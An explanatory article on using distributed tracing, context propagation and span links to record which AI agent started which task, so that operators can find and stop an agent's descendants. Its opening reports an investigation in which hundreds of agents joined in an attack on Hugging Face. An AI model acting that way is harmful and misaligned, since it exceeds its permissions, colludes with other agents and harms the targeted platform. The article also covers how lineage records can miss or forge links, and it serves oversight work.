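# Distributed tracing and context propagation for recording which AI agent started which task

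## What a lineage record is and why someone would need one

Distributed tracing is a technique for following one piece of work through a computer system made up of many separate programs. Each program attaches identifiers to its share of the work and passes them on to whatever it calls next, so that an engineer can rebuild the chain of causes, from a click on a web page down to a read from a disk. Engineers developed it for large websites. It is now also useful for AI agents, because agents start other work and someone may later need to find out what they started.

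A company's agent may run for several days, handing parts of its job to other agents, putting work on queues, calling outside services and writing its own scripts. If something looks wrong, someone on the operations team has to list everything the agent started, either to stop that work or to establish afterwards what happened. How complete can that list be?

A *lineage record* is stored data that shows which task started which. Traces can serve as one, and so can a job scheduler's table or an operating system's log of processes. A *task* is any unit of work that can run on its own: an agent run, a job, a process, or a call to a program on another machine. An *agent* is a program in which a language model chooses the next actions and carries them out with tools, such as a search engine or a command line. A *subagent* is an agent that another agent started to do part of its work. Subagents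 can start their own subagents; a speaker in an OpenAI talk on governing agents gave the ability to "recursively create new sub-agents" as an example of what agents do. A task's *descendants* are all the tasks it started, directly or through other tasks.

Demand for such lists grew in 2026. In July, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were meant to work separately, joined in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to an investigation reported in Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. The security company CrowdStrike has since begun selling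 a tool that terminates an agent and blocks it from launching again. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time, and proving afterward what it did". He has a commercial interest in the subject, but his objection is sound because a stop command needs a target.

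The usual advice is to keep an inventory of agents. IT Brew quotes an executive at the certificate company DigiCert who tells IT departments to list all their agents and give each workload an identity. That helps, but a list of agents would omit other things they started, such as queued jobs and background processes. Homeland Security News Wire recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders agents to stop while they are working as a team, then checks that they have lost their access and are doing nothing. The check covers only the tasks the tester knows about.

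Guidance on agents tends to treat tracing and stopping separately. OpenAI's white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* has one section on attributability and another on interruptibility, and the companion report to the Singapore AI safety institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists Traceable Identity, Auditability and Interruptibility as three of its ten principles. For an agent that has started other agents, directly or indirectly, interruptibility depends on traceable identity and auditability.

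An auditor wants to know more than which agent started which task. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a correct final answer doesn't show which evidence supported it or whether the tool calls were justified. It proposes recording execution provenance, a graph of an agent run whose nodes include retrieved documents, tool calls and delegation steps, and whose edges have types such as support or cause. A lineage record is a small part of that graph, with only one type of edge, "started". It doesn't explain why an agent delegated a task, but it may be enough for stopping the work, provided that nobody has altered the record. The paper, which surveys 71 works, found little reporting of traces protected against tampering.

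### Spans and traces

The unit of tracing is the *span*, the record of one timed operation. A *trace* is all the spans that share one trace identifier. *Traces*, a documentation page of OpenTelemetry, the dominant tracing standard, gives an example with three spans called "hello", "hello-greetings" and "hello-salutations". Each has its own span identifier, and all three carry the same trace identifier. The parent field of "hello" is empty, which makes it the root. The parent field of the other two holds the span identifier of "hello", so they are its children. The spans in a trace can come from different machines in different data centres, because the software that draws the tree only has to match parent fields to span identifiers.

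For the match to work, a program must receive the identifier of the operation that called it. Each operation passes the next a small set of identifiers and flags, called the *trace context*, so that the next can record its parent. Passing this context is called *context propagation*, and the code that passes it and creates the spans is called *instrumentation*. When service X calls service Y, the instrumentation in X adds the trace context to the outgoing message, and the instrumentation in Y reads it and writes X's span identifier into the parent field of a new span. If X fails to send the context, Y's span becomes the root of a new trace with no visible tie to X. If Y has no instrumentation, no span is created for Y. Both failures leave a *broken edge*, meaning that one task started another but no record connects them.

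To list an agent's descendants, one starts with the agent's own span, collects every span that has it as a parent, then collects the children of those spans, and repeats until no new spans appear. If a parent link is broken, this search misses the task below it and everything that task went on to start, even if the instrumentation further down is perfect.

Agent runs fit this model well. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different Wang and Zhang) recorded runs of nine agent frameworks on 23 benchmarks as spans. The top span represents the whole run, and each model call or tool call sits under the operation that led to it. The aim was to compare how the frameworks plan, use tools and recover from errors. The monitor attaches to the points that each framework exposes to outside code, which is enough for that comparison. If a tool call starts work outside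 the framework, that work needs its own instrumentation.

### Where tracing came from

Tracing's original purpose explains much of what it leaves out. *X-Trace* (Fonseca, Porter and colleagues, 2007), which describes an early tracing system from the University of California, Berkeley, uses Wikipedia as its example. In June 2006 the site ran on 33 web caches, 4 load balancers, 105 web servers and 14 database servers. If a user edited a page, reloaded it and got the old version, some cache was returning stale data. Even if every server kept logs, engineers trying to find that cache had no common way to tell which logs to open or how to connect their entries.

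X-Trace put a task identifier into the user's request. Every program and network layer that supported the system copied the identifier into whatever it sent as a result, and reported its actions to a separate store. The user could then use these reports to rebuild what Fonseca and colleagues called the task tree. They tried it on a photo-hosting website and on an overlay network, which routes messages on top of the ordinary internet, and quickly found six faults they had planted there.

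Google had a similar problem on a larger scale. A single web search could involve thousands of machines, and when one was slow, engineers often could not tell which service was causing the delay. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the tracing system that Google had by then run for over two years. Its terms "span", "parent" and "trace context" are still used. The system was practical because the team put the instrumentation into a few libraries that nearly every Google program already used, so other teams had to do almost nothing, and because it recorded only a small fraction of requests.

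Outside Google, two overlapping open projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, merged in May 2019 to form OpenTelemetry. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a nonprofit for infrastructure software, hosts OpenTelemetry and promoted it to "graduated", the foundation's mark of maturity, in May 2026. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) reports more than 1.36 billion downloads of the JavaScript package alone in twelve months. OpenTelemetry added agents recently, and its own post on the graduation lists agentic workflows as an area for future work and calls its conventions for generative AI "emerging".

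### Finding a fault and finding everything

Sigelman and colleagues write that a tracing infrastructure has to record all the work that a system does "on behalf of a given initiator". Taken literally, that would give an operator the full list of tasks that an agent run started. But the first production version of Dapper kept on average only one trace in 1,024. This was enough for busy services, where a pattern worth noticing "will surface thousands of times". If a fault affects 5,000 requests, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is above 99 percent. A particular agent run happens only once, so the chance that the sample includes it is one in 1,024. Sampling therefore works for an engineer diagnosing a slow service, who can use any example of the slowness, but not for an operator investigating a misbehaving agent, who needs that specific run and all of its branches.

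An operator can pay to keep every trace of every agent, which removes the obstacle of sampling, but engineers and operators still interpret missing reports differently. When Fonseca and colleagues crashed a machine in their overlay network, they located the crash by finding the point in the tree after which no reports arrived. They warned that lost reports could therefore suggest a failure where there was none. An engineer misled this way loses an hour checking a healthy machine. An operator listing a task's descendants would instead conclude that the task had started nothing, and would leave a live task off the list.

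Small gaps in coverage also matter more in a lineage record than in performance tracing. At Google, 40 C++ and 33 Java applications, out of thousands, needed manual help to pass the trace context on correctly, and a very small number of programs communicated in ways that Dapper did not cover. This hardly mattered for work on slow searches, but when someone is looking for one agent's descendants, the work may have passed through one of those programs.

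### An agent with eight descendants

Suppose a coordinator agent, R, starts two subagents, A and B, which start further work through ordinary software mechanisms such as a queue or a durable workflow engine. A queue holds messages until a worker program collects them. A durable workflow engine writes every step of a long-running procedure to an ordered log so that the procedure can resume after a crash.

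| Task | What it is | Started by | How it started |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | subagent | R | direct call |
| B | subagent | R | direct call |
| C | worker job | A | takes three messages of A's from a queue, in one batch with two from an unrelated agent |
| D | delayed job | C | C schedules it for 45 days later |
| E | remote job at an outside company | B | B calls the company's API, its interface for other programs |
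| F | script | B | B writes it and runs it |
| G | background process | F | F leaves it running |
| H | child workflow | A | A starts it in a durable workflow engine |

R has eight descendants, A to H, but someone who looks only at its direct calls finds two. Stopping them all would not be simple even with a complete list. Killing C in the middle of its batch also interrupts the work of the unrelated agent. D is only an entry in a schedule until the day it runs, so there is no process to kill before then. E runs on an outside company's machines, so R's operator can at most ask that company to end it.

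Two measures describe how good a list is. *Recall* is the share of the true descendants that the list contains, and *precision* is the share of the list that are true descendants. With T for the set of true descendants and L for the list:

recall = |L ∩ T| / |T|  and  precision = |L ∩ T| / |L|

If the operator's list contains A, B, C, F, H and one job that belongs to someone else, five of its six entries are correct, so precision is 5/6. The list misses three of the eight descendants, so recall is 5/8.

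For a shutdown, recall matters more than precision. A missed task keeps running and may start others, while a wrong entry interrupts legitimate work, which is usually a smaller harm. Precision still matters, because switching off every machine in a building would give perfect recall for the tasks running there but would also stop all the legitimate work. In an audit that assigns blame, a wrong entry is itself a serious error.

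Unfortunately, recall is also harder to check than precision. An operator can test precision by examining each entry on the list, but the tasks that lower recall are missing from it. Sigelman and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to work out what share of Google's processes supported tracing. A process that produces no trace data is "invisible to Dapper", so they could only estimate, from how widespread their libraries were, that nearly all processes supported it. The operator likewise has to use knowledge of the ways the agent could have started work to argue that the list is complete.

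The search is less likely to find anything further from R, because every connection along the path must be in the record. Suppose that each of the eight connections in R's tree is recorded with probability p, independently of the others. The search then finds A and B with probability p each, C, E, F and H, which are two steps from R, with probability p² each, and D and G, which are three steps away, with probability p³ each. The expected recall is (2p + 4p² + 2p³)/8, and the probability that the list is complete is p⁸. At p = 0.9, the expected recall is 81 percent and the list is complete 43 percent of the time. At p = 0.99, the expected recall is 98 percent and the list is complete 92 percent of the time. An agent could build a much larger tree than this in several days.

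Real connections do not fail independently. If the queue between A and C carries no trace context, that edge is missing on every run, and R's list omits both C and D, however good the rest of the instrumentation is.

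## How trace identifiers travel from one task to the next

The simplest connection in the example is the direct call from the coordinator R to its subagent B. Suppose that B runs on another machine and that R reaches it with an ordinary web request. The trace shows that R started B only if four steps succeed:

1. R's instrumentation creates a span for the outgoing call, with a new span identifier and the trace identifier of R's run.
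2. Before the request leaves, a component called a propagator writes both identifiers into it. OpenTelemetry's *Propagators API* calls this operation *inject*, and calls whatever holds the identifiers on the way the *carrier*. Here the carrier is the request's headers, the labelled lines that come before its content.
3. A propagator on B's side reads the identifiers out of the headers. This is *extract*.
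4. B's instrumentation creates a span with the same trace identifier and writes the span identifier it received into the parent field.

R and B then send their spans to the trace store separately, and only the copied identifier connects them.

Steps 2 and 3 can fail without anyone noticing. OpenTelemetry requires propagators to do nothing unless someone has configured them, although some platforms come with them switched on. If extract can't parse what it finds, it must not raise an error. B then does its work as usual, and its span becomes the root of a new trace. Failing silently is sensible for monitoring software, which shouldn't be able to bring down a website, but a company could lose edges this way for months before it needs the record.

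### The traceparent header

Tracing systems used to have their own headers, such as B3 for the open-source tracer Zipkin and X-Google-Cloud-Trace for Google's cloud, as the W3C (World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web) recalls in a post about their replacement. The replacement is a single header called `traceparent`, which every vendor's tools can read. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) gives this example:

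`traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The value is 55 characters long. Hyphens separate its four fields, and two hexadecimal digits stand for each byte.

| Field | Value in the example | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 00 | 1 byte | the format of the header |
| Trace ID | 0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c | 16 bytes | the trace that the request belongs to |
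| Parent ID | b7ad6b7169203331 | 8 bytes | the caller's span |
| Flags | 01 | 1 byte | on-off settings; here, that the caller may have recorded the trace |

The third field's name is confusing because the field holds the sender's own span identifier, which becomes the parent identifier only when the receiver copies it into a new span.

A receiver must ignore the header if either identifier is all zeros or contains an invalid character, including a capital letter. It then starts a new trace, so a homemade script that writes its identifiers in capitals would break the link between its task and the next, even if the identifiers were otherwise correct.

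Now B calls the outside company's interface to start the remote job E. B's instrumentation keeps the trace ID and replaces the parent ID with the identifier of B's own span. If the outside company continues the trace, which it may not, E does the same for any call that it makes. With the identifiers from W3C's example, the three headers are:

```
R to B:     00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
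B to E:     00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
E onwards:  00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b9c7c989f97918e1-01
```

W3C allows a program that records nothing to forward the header unchanged, as proxies usually do. If B did this, E's span would have R's span as its parent. B would be missing from the record, but E and everything below it would still be connected to R.

### Ancestors and children

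The third header still carries R's trace ID but not R's span ID, because each header carries only the immediate caller's span ID. The rest of the ancestry exists only in the store, so to establish that R is an ancestor of whatever E called, someone has to fetch the spans of E and B and follow their parent fields upwards.

Suppose B passes the context on correctly, but its own span never reaches the store. E's parent field then holds an identifier that matches no stored span, so a search that follows parent links down from R finds neither B nor E. A search for R's trace ID still finds E, and the unmatched parent identifier shows that a task between R and E is missing. But if a larger job started R, this search also returns that job's other work, which does not descend from R. And if a program along the way started a new trace, the search misses everything below that program, because those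 spans have a different trace ID.

If E's span goes missing, there is no such clue. A span records its parent but not its children, so B's span looks complete even without E's.

Many libraries create a span on the caller's side for each outgoing call, so the store may show that B sent a request to the outside company and that no span followed from it. An operator can use such spans as a list of places to check. But these spans look the same whether the receiver answered a simple question or started fifty jobs, and a call made through an uninstrumented library leaves no span.

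The parent has no list of its children partly because each child generates its own identifier after the parent has sent the request. A response could carry that identifier back. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) includes a planned mechanism for putting context into responses, mainly so that web browsers can read it. If the parent kept the returned identifiers, it could compare them with the spans in the store to find lost spans. This would not reveal a child without instrumentation, which would have no identifier to return, and a job that starts after the response has been sent would need another way to report its identifier.

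### Holding context inside a program

A program has to keep track of which span it is working under between receiving one request and sending the next. OpenTelemetry's *Context* specification defines an object for this purpose, which holds the trace context and any other data that should travel with the work. Code can't change the object after creating it. Setting a new value creates a copy instead, so two branches of the work can't overwrite each other's data.

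In Go, programmers pass the context from function to function as an argument. This is tedious but easy to inspect, because a function that receives no context has none to pass on. A programmer can still break the trace by passing an empty context.

In Java, Python and Node.js, application code usually doesn't have to handle the trace context directly. Java keeps the context in storage attached to the current thread, which is a sequence of instructions that a program can run alongside others. Python and Node.js have similar storage that follows an asynchronous task, which is a piece of work that can pause and resume while other work runs. Instrumentation can then find the current span without changes to the application's code, as long as the storage can follow the work.

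Trace context often fails to reach work that runs in parallel. In SoftwareMill's *Propagating OpenTelemetry context when using virtual threads and structured concurrency*, a Java demonstration made its calls in parallel and produced three separate traces instead of one, because the new threads had not inherited the storage of the thread that started them. A coordinator that launches A and B in parallel could lose the recorded links to both, even though the calls themselves would work.

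The usual remedy is to capture the context when the program hands over a job and restore it when the job runs. OpenTelemetry's *Java Executors* instrumentation does this automatically for the common thread pools, which are sets of threads kept ready for incoming jobs. The context passed on must include the trace data. In a GitHub bug report, a developer using the Java framework Helidon had wrapped a thread pool in Helidon's own function for passing context between threads, but a long-running task still got a new trace ID because the function passed on only the data used for logging. Adding OpenTelemetry's wrapper as well fixed the problem.

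Callbacks, functions that a program passes to other code to call later, have the same weakness. A library that queues callbacks itself may run them with no context, or with the context of whatever is running at the time. Python's asynchronous tasks copy the context when they start, but a new thread usually begins without it.

Unlike a missing context, a wrong one can create a false link between tasks that looks exactly like a genuine one. OpenTelemetry specifies that code which attaches a context to a thread should detach it afterwards. If a pooled thread keeps the context of its last job, the next job may record an unrelated span as its parent. That adds a false entry to the unrelated span's list of child tasks, which lowers that list's precision, and removes a true entry from the real parent's list, which lowers its recall.

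### What tracestate and baggage can carry

Two more headers can travel with `traceparent`, and either could hold an identifier for the agent at the top of the tree.

`tracestate` is for the tracing vendors' own data. It holds up to 32 entries, each with a key and a value of at most 256 characters. In W3C's example, a client traced by a vendor called Congo sends a request to a server traced by another called Rojo, and the server's next request carries this:

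`tracestate: rojo=00f067aa0ba902b7,congo=t61rcWkgMzE`

The Congo value encodes the client's span identifier, which is no longer in `traceparent`. Such values cannot be relied on to give the full path back to the root, because each key may appear only once. If the request returns to a system traced by Congo, the new position replaces the old one.

A company could add its own `tracestate` entry to identify the root agent. According to an OpenTelemetry post on sampling, OpenTelemetry's software both propagates `tracestate` values and records them in span data, so every recorded span would contain the root identifier without further work. But a receiver that rejects `traceparent` must also discard `tracestate`, so the root identifier would be lost along with the trace ID it was meant to back up.

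`baggage` is a separate header for data that the application defines. *Backstitch* (2026) reports that production systems already pass labels along with requests, such as routing instructions, markers for test traffic, and identity and attribution data. A root agent's identifier would also be attribution data. R would set it once, for example as `root=` followed by a 32-digit random number, and each later program would pass it on.

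W3C's *Propagation format for distributed context* (2024) makes baggage independent of Trace Context, so an identifier carried in baggage can survive when a program starts a new trace, which is its main advantage over the trace ID. Baggage doesn't prevent losses between threads, because OpenTelemetry keeps it in the same context object as the trace identifiers and both are lost together. Each program also has to copy the identifier into its spans or logs so that operators can search for it.

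Programs should forward baggage but may alter it. A platform must forward every entry if the header contains no more than 64 entries and is no larger than 8,192 bytes. If the header exceeds either limit, the platform may drop entries in any order, so the root identifier could be dropped first.

Ordinary start-up code can overwrite the root identifier. Under OpenTelemetry's *Baggage API*, a new value replaces any existing value with the same name. If every agent sets `root` to its own identifier when it starts, B overwrites R's, and E then appears to belong to a tree that begins at B. To prevent this, the code has to set `root` only when it has no existing value.

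### A root identifier or the whole path

Suppose context always arrives, but each of R's eight descendants gets its span into the store with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A search along parent links finds a task only if its own span and every span between it and R were stored, so expected recall is 81 percent, as in the earlier example. If every span carries a root identifier, the search needs only the task's own span, and expected recall rises to 90 percent. The chance of a complete list stays at 43 percent, because it requires all eight spans either way. An intact trace ID gives the same improvement when the trace begins at R, so the root identifier is most useful where traces restart or where R is part of a larger trace.

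A label containing only "R" also can't separate one branch from another. If the operator wants to stop B and its descendants but leave A running, the label can't show whether a task descends from B when the connection between them is missing. If each span instead carried the span identifier of every ancestor, it would show its complete line of descent even if none of those ancestors had been recorded.

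Recording the full path makes the header grow with every generation. A root identifier written as above takes 37 bytes at any depth. A path written as `path=` and a series of 16-digit identifiers separated by dots takes 17*d* + 4 bytes for *d* ancestors, which is 174 bytes for ten and 1,704 for a hundred. The guaranteed space in baggage would hold 481 ancestors if nothing else used it. Few agent trees will be that deep, though a task that keeps scheduling its own successor could reach that depth. A single `tracestate` value has room for only 15 ancestors. W3C also recommends that programs short of space first remove entries longer than 128 characters, and a path would exceed that length at its eighth ancestor.

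*Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (2021) describes a compromise for spans that a program chooses not to record. The program passes on the identifier of the last recorded ancestor, because the unrecorded span's own identifier would match nothing in the store. It also passes on a small number that counts the spans skipped since that ancestor. The next recorded task can then be attached to the ancestor, and the count shows how many generations are missing. This method can't repair the loss of a span that the program meant to keep, because the loss wasn't known when the program passed on the identifier.

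Longer labels also reveal more. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* warns that trace IDs, span IDs and baggage sent to outside services may reveal a company's internal architecture. A supplier that received the full path could see how many layers of agents stood above each request and which requests shared an ancestor. A root identifier reveals less, but a supplier could still use it to link every request from an agent run that lasted for days. W3C considers such linking through `traceparent` a theoretical concern more than a practical one. A random number is still safer than an agent's or customer's name, and the company can keep the table that explains it in-house. The Baggage API must also offer a way to clear all baggage before a call to an untrusted program, but this also removes the root identifier.

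None of these labels proves who wrote it. OpenTelemetry's guidance warns about forged headers from outside. A program that copied R's identifiers into an unrelated request would also make that request look like a descendant of R.

I think a root identifier is worth including in any system that runs agents, since it costs so little.

### The status of the standard

Trace Context Level 1 first became a Recommendation, W3C's term for a completed standard, on 6 February 2020, and W3C's *Trace Context publication history* dates the current edition to 23 November 2021. W3C (2023) announced on 18 April that year that Level 2 had become a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which W3C gathers experience from implementers. A revised draft followed in March 2024. The August 2025 charter still listed Level 2 as a Candidate Recommendation, with completion expected by the end of that year, but the working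 group was still closing comments on the specification in April 2026, according to a W3C (2026) activity digest. The same charter listed Baggage at the candidate stage, with completion expected by mid-2026.

OpenTelemetry's specification already calls for propagators to follow Level 2 of W3C Trace Context. The change from Level 1 matters little for lineage because the parent field is the same in both versions. The main addition is a flag showing that the trace ID contains at least seven random bytes, which helps programs make consistent sampling decisions.

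The W3C charter of 2025 dropped a plan to define how trace context should travel over protocols other than HTTP, the protocol of web requests, and this change may matter more for agents. Both levels define headers for HTTP, so R's direct calls to A and B can use the standard header as it is. For the messages that A puts on a queue, the sender and receiver need some other agreement about where the identifiers go.

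## Parents, children and links in the recorded graph

Suppose every message A puts on the queue arrives with its trace context intact. The worker that runs job C takes five messages in one batch, three from A and two from an unrelated agent. It therefore receives five sets of identifiers, but C's span has only one parent field.

OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API* allows a span at most one parent but any number of children. A child must also take its parent's trace ID. These rules make every trace a tree. Other connections can be recorded with a *span link*, a reference from one span to another that is not its parent, possibly in another trace. A link contains the other span's trace context and, optionally, attributes, which are labels that programmers can choose freely. A span can have any number of links, so C's span can have one for each message. Packt's *Correlating spans with links* suggests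 thinking of the links in such a case as several parents of one span.

### Work that does not fit a tree

If C's instrumentation could record only one of the five messages as the parent, it would have to discard the other four. With one of A's messages as the parent, the graph would omit the unrelated agent's connection to C. If the parent were one of the other agent's messages, C would be in that agent's trace, and a search from R would miss both C and the delayed job D.

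Merged results have the same difficulty. Suppose R waits for A and B to finish and then combines their findings in one operation, which depends on both subagents. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* recommends linking the combining span to all the operations it combines and leaving its parent field empty, because a parent usually starts before its child and ends after it, whereas A and B end before the combining span starts. But a span without a parent always gets a new trace ID, so the combining span would start a separate trace, and anything R started from it would be connected to R only through the links. It would be safer to keep R's own span as the parent and add links to A and B.

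OpenTelemetry lets a span be a parent after it has ended, so D could be a child of C even though D starts 45 days later. But the resulting trace would last 45 days. On a chart 2,000 pixels wide, each pixel would cover about 32 minutes, and C's own work would probably be too short to see. For long-running work that a quick request started, the *Overview* suggests a new trace with a link back to the old one.

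### What OpenTelemetry recommends for messages

An enhancement proposal numbered OTEP 220, OpenTelemetry's *Span structure for messaging scenarios*, set out to define which spans messaging software should create and how those spans relate to each other. The current rules are in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for messaging spans*, which still has the status "Development". Applied to A's messages, they work like this:

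1. A's instrumentation creates a "Create" span for each of the three messages and attaches that span's context to the message. The conventions call this the message's *creation context*.
2. A "Send" span covers the sending of all three messages and links to their creation contexts.
3. When the worker fetches the batch, its "Receive" span links to the creation contexts of all five messages.

The conventions use links by default partly because a span can have only one parent. Links are also the only structure that works for every kind of messaging system, and a worker may already be handling another operation when a message arrives. For example, a queue may deliver a message to the worker through a web request. By default, the span for processing the message is then a child of the web request's span and has a link to the message's creation context. Because the agent that sent the message is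 found through the link, someone who looked only at the parent field would conclude that the queue had started the job.

Two optional parts of the conventions are important for lineage. A "Receive" span covers only the handover of messages to the worker. The work that follows belongs in a "Process" span, but the conventions don't require one if the worker fetches its own messages. Without it, the record could show that C received A's messages but not connect C to D. "Create" spans are also optional. If A's instrumentation omits them, all three messages carry the context of the single "Send" span. The search can still find C, but the trace doesn't show which message led to which later job.

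When a worker handles a single message, the instrumentation may make the creation context the parent. OpenTelemetry asks developers to document which structure they use. It also asks them to keep the old default in existing instrumentation that follows version 1.24.0 or earlier until the conventions become stable. A company with several messaging libraries could therefore have parent fields for some queues and links for others, so a search for descendants has to follow both.

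### One long trace or several linked ones

Engineers can often either continue a trace through a queue or start a new one with a link. Shamieh, Eastham and colleagues describe the trade-off in *Tracing asynchronous systems in your event-driven architecture*, written for customers of Datadog, which sells monitoring software. A single trace gives one easy-to-read timeline and suits systems where one organisation controls every component. It becomes hard to read when work branches many times or waits for days, and a busy system can produce traces with thousands of spans. Separate traces stay small, and links can connect them even where there are several causes or where components belong to someone else, but the engineer has to move from trace to trace to see the whole workflow. Shamieh and colleagues report that many teams use both.

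These are mainly arguments about readability. A single trace also helps someone listing an agent's descendants, because a search by trace ID can still find E when B's span is missing. Suppose C starts a new trace and its span never reaches the store. D's span then refers to an identifier that matches no stored span, and the new trace's ID appears nowhere in R's trace. The system may also sample the two traces separately, so it could keep A's side of the link and delete C's.

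A root identifier in baggage would help when traces restart, but a batch is awkward for baggage too. The `root` entry can hold only one value, and C's five messages come from two roots. If the worker processes each message under that message's context, each piece of work gets the right label. If it processes the batch as a whole, the programmer has to write code that combines the labels into a list, or one agent's identifier will be lost.

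### Links point backwards

A's span can't contain a link to C when A sends its messages, because C's span doesn't exist yet. By the time it does, A's span may have ended, and OpenTelemetry doesn't allow adding links to a span that has ended. So C's span holds the link, which points back to A.

This makes it easy to find what caused C, because C's own span records it. Finding what A started requires a search for every span that links to one of A's. Parent fields also point backwards, but a parent and its children share a trace ID, so the software can fetch all the spans with that ID and work out each one's children. Spans linked across traces have different trace IDs, so without some preparation, the only way to find the spans that followed A's messages is to read every span stored since A sent them.

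The store prepares by keeping a *reverse index*, a table that lists, for each span, the later spans that refer to it. When C's span arrives, the store adds C to the entries for all five messages. A product can do this for its users. For example, Datadog's *Span Links* describes a display in which engineers can follow links in both directions. Before relying on links, a company should check whether its store can find the later spans that refer to a given span across traces, and whether programs can run that search as well as people using a display.

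Datadog also accepts links from an earlier span to a later one. These make a trace easier to read, but they cause errors in a search that reverses every link. If A's span had a forward link to C, the search would wrongly list A as a descendant of C. An operator who wanted to stop only C would then get a list that included A and everything A had started. Comparing start times catches most of these errors, since a task can't begin before the task that started it, although clocks on different machines may disagree slightly.

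Links can also be missing from a span that otherwise arrives intact. Google Cloud's trace format includes a count of the links its software dropped to stay within a maximum. For a very large batch, the count would show that some causes were missing but not which ones.

### Links without a standard type

A more serious weakness of links is that the same kind of link can mean "A started C" or "R used B's results". In the combining operation, for example, R's span has a link to B. If the operator wants to stop B and its descendants, a search that follows this link backwards finds R's combining step and then everything R started from that step. The list would therefore include work that belongs to R, which is B's parent.

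In OpenTelemetry specification issue 826, *Non-immediate and Non-causal Links between Spans*, the developer eyakimov-bbg complained that the specification offered only "a very basic level of parent and an arbitrary link". The developer argued that systems often have more information about how two operations relate but no way to express it.

The projects that merged into OpenTelemetry did give their references types. OpenCensus marked each link as CHILD, PARENT or UNKNOWN. OpenTracing let a span have any number of references to earlier spans, each of type `ChildOf` or `FollowsFrom`. Both types mean that the earlier span caused the later one, but only `ChildOf` means that the earlier operation depends on the later one. R waits for its subagents, so A would have a `ChildOf` reference to R. A doesn't wait for the worker to process its messages, so C would have a `FollowsFrom` reference to each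 of A's messages, and two more to the other agent's. OpenTracing left types for non-causal relationships, such as two operations stuck in the same queue, to a future version, but the project is now archived.

`FollowsFrom` would be useful to someone shutting an agent down, because it marks tasks whose results nothing is waiting for, and these are more likely to outlive whatever started them. But neither `FollowsFrom` nor `ChildOf` was designed to distinguish starting a task from supplying it with information.

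A converter for older programs preserves part of this. OpenTelemetry's *OpenTracing Compatibility* says that if a span has several references, the converter should make the first `ChildOf` reference its parent, or the first reference if none has that type. It must also keep every reference as a link, with the type in an attribute called `opentracing.ref_type`. If C's references were all `FollowsFrom` and the one to the unrelated agent's message came first, C would join that agent's trace. C would still have its links to A, so a search would miss C only if it ignored links.

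W3C's standard for provenance, meaning the history of how something came about, draws the distinction that lineage needs. In W3C's *PROV-DM*, an *activity* is something that happens over a period of time, such as a task, and an *entity* is a thing, such as a message. The relation `wasStartedBy` connects an activity to the entity that triggered it, to the activity that produced the trigger, or to both. The relation `wasInformedBy` means that one activity used something another had produced. W3C's example is a driver who pays a fine after a government agency has issued a speeding ticket. In this notation, the two connections that look alike as span links become:

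```
wasStartedBy(C, message1, A, -)
wasInformedBy(combine, B)
```

The first line records that A started C with a message, and the dash stands for the unknown time. The second records only that R's combining step used something from B. To find which tasks to stop, an investigator would follow only `wasStartedBy`. If B had been producing false results, the investigator would also follow `wasInformedBy` to find the tasks that had relied on them.

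The group that wrote the standard found this boundary hard to draw. An early draft had a separate relation for one activity starting another. *Start by Activity is Communication; drop it* (Lebo, 2012) called this relation "just a simple case of communication". Moreau (2012), an editor of the standard, told a confused colleague that `wasStartedBy` was about control, while `wasInformedBy` was about information passing between activities already under way. The next day he removed the separate relation. In the finished standard, `wasStartedBy` can name the starting activity, but this is optional, so a valid record can give a task's start time without naming what started it.

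PROV only supplies a vocabulary, and some program still has to detect and record that A started C. A company could get much of the benefit by adding an attribute such as `relation=started_by` to its own span links. But it would have to add the attribute in every library that creates links, and links from other companies' software wouldn't have it.

Until there is a standard link type, which links to follow depends on the purpose. For a shutdown, it makes sense to follow all links and have someone check the tasks reached only through an untyped link. For assigning blame, an untyped link is only a reason to investigate further.

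### Searching for descendants

The version of the descendant search below follows links in reverse as well as parent fields. It is a breadth-first search, so it looks at all the spans one step from the root, then those two steps away, and so on.

```
# Build the reverse index.
for each span s in the store:
    if s has a parent:
        add s to next[s.parent]
    for each link in s.links:
        add s to next[link.target]

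# Search from the agent's own span.
visited = {root}
queue = [root]
while queue is not empty:
    x = remove the first span from queue
    for each span y in next[x]:
        if y is not in visited:
            add y to visited
            add y to the end of queue

return visited without root
```

The index should identify each span by its trace ID and span ID together, since links cross from one trace to another. The `visited` set ensures that the search handles each span only once, although there may be several routes to it. It also prevents an endless loop. Programmers can add links to a span after it has started, so two spans running at the same time can link to each other.

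With the index, search time grows in proportion to the number of spans and connections below the root. The search returns a list of spans, which the operator still has to match to tasks, for instance by a job number in each span's attributes.

Suppose that the store has every span in R's tree. C's span has links to its five messages, D's has a link to C's, and all the other connections are parent fields. If the search ignores links, it proceeds as follows:

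1. From R it finds A and B.
2. From A it finds the three message spans and the child workflow H. From B it finds the remote job E and the script F.
3. From F it finds the background process G.

The search then stops, because no span has one of A's message spans as its parent. The list contains six of the eight descendants, a recall of 75 percent, even though the instrumentation worked correctly. When the search also follows links, it reaches C from A's messages and then D from C, which raises recall to 100 percent. It meets C three times, once for each message, and uses `visited` to discard the repeats.

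Precision is also 100 percent, since A did start C. But C is still working for the unrelated agent too, so an operator who acts on a correct list of descendants can harm that agent's work.

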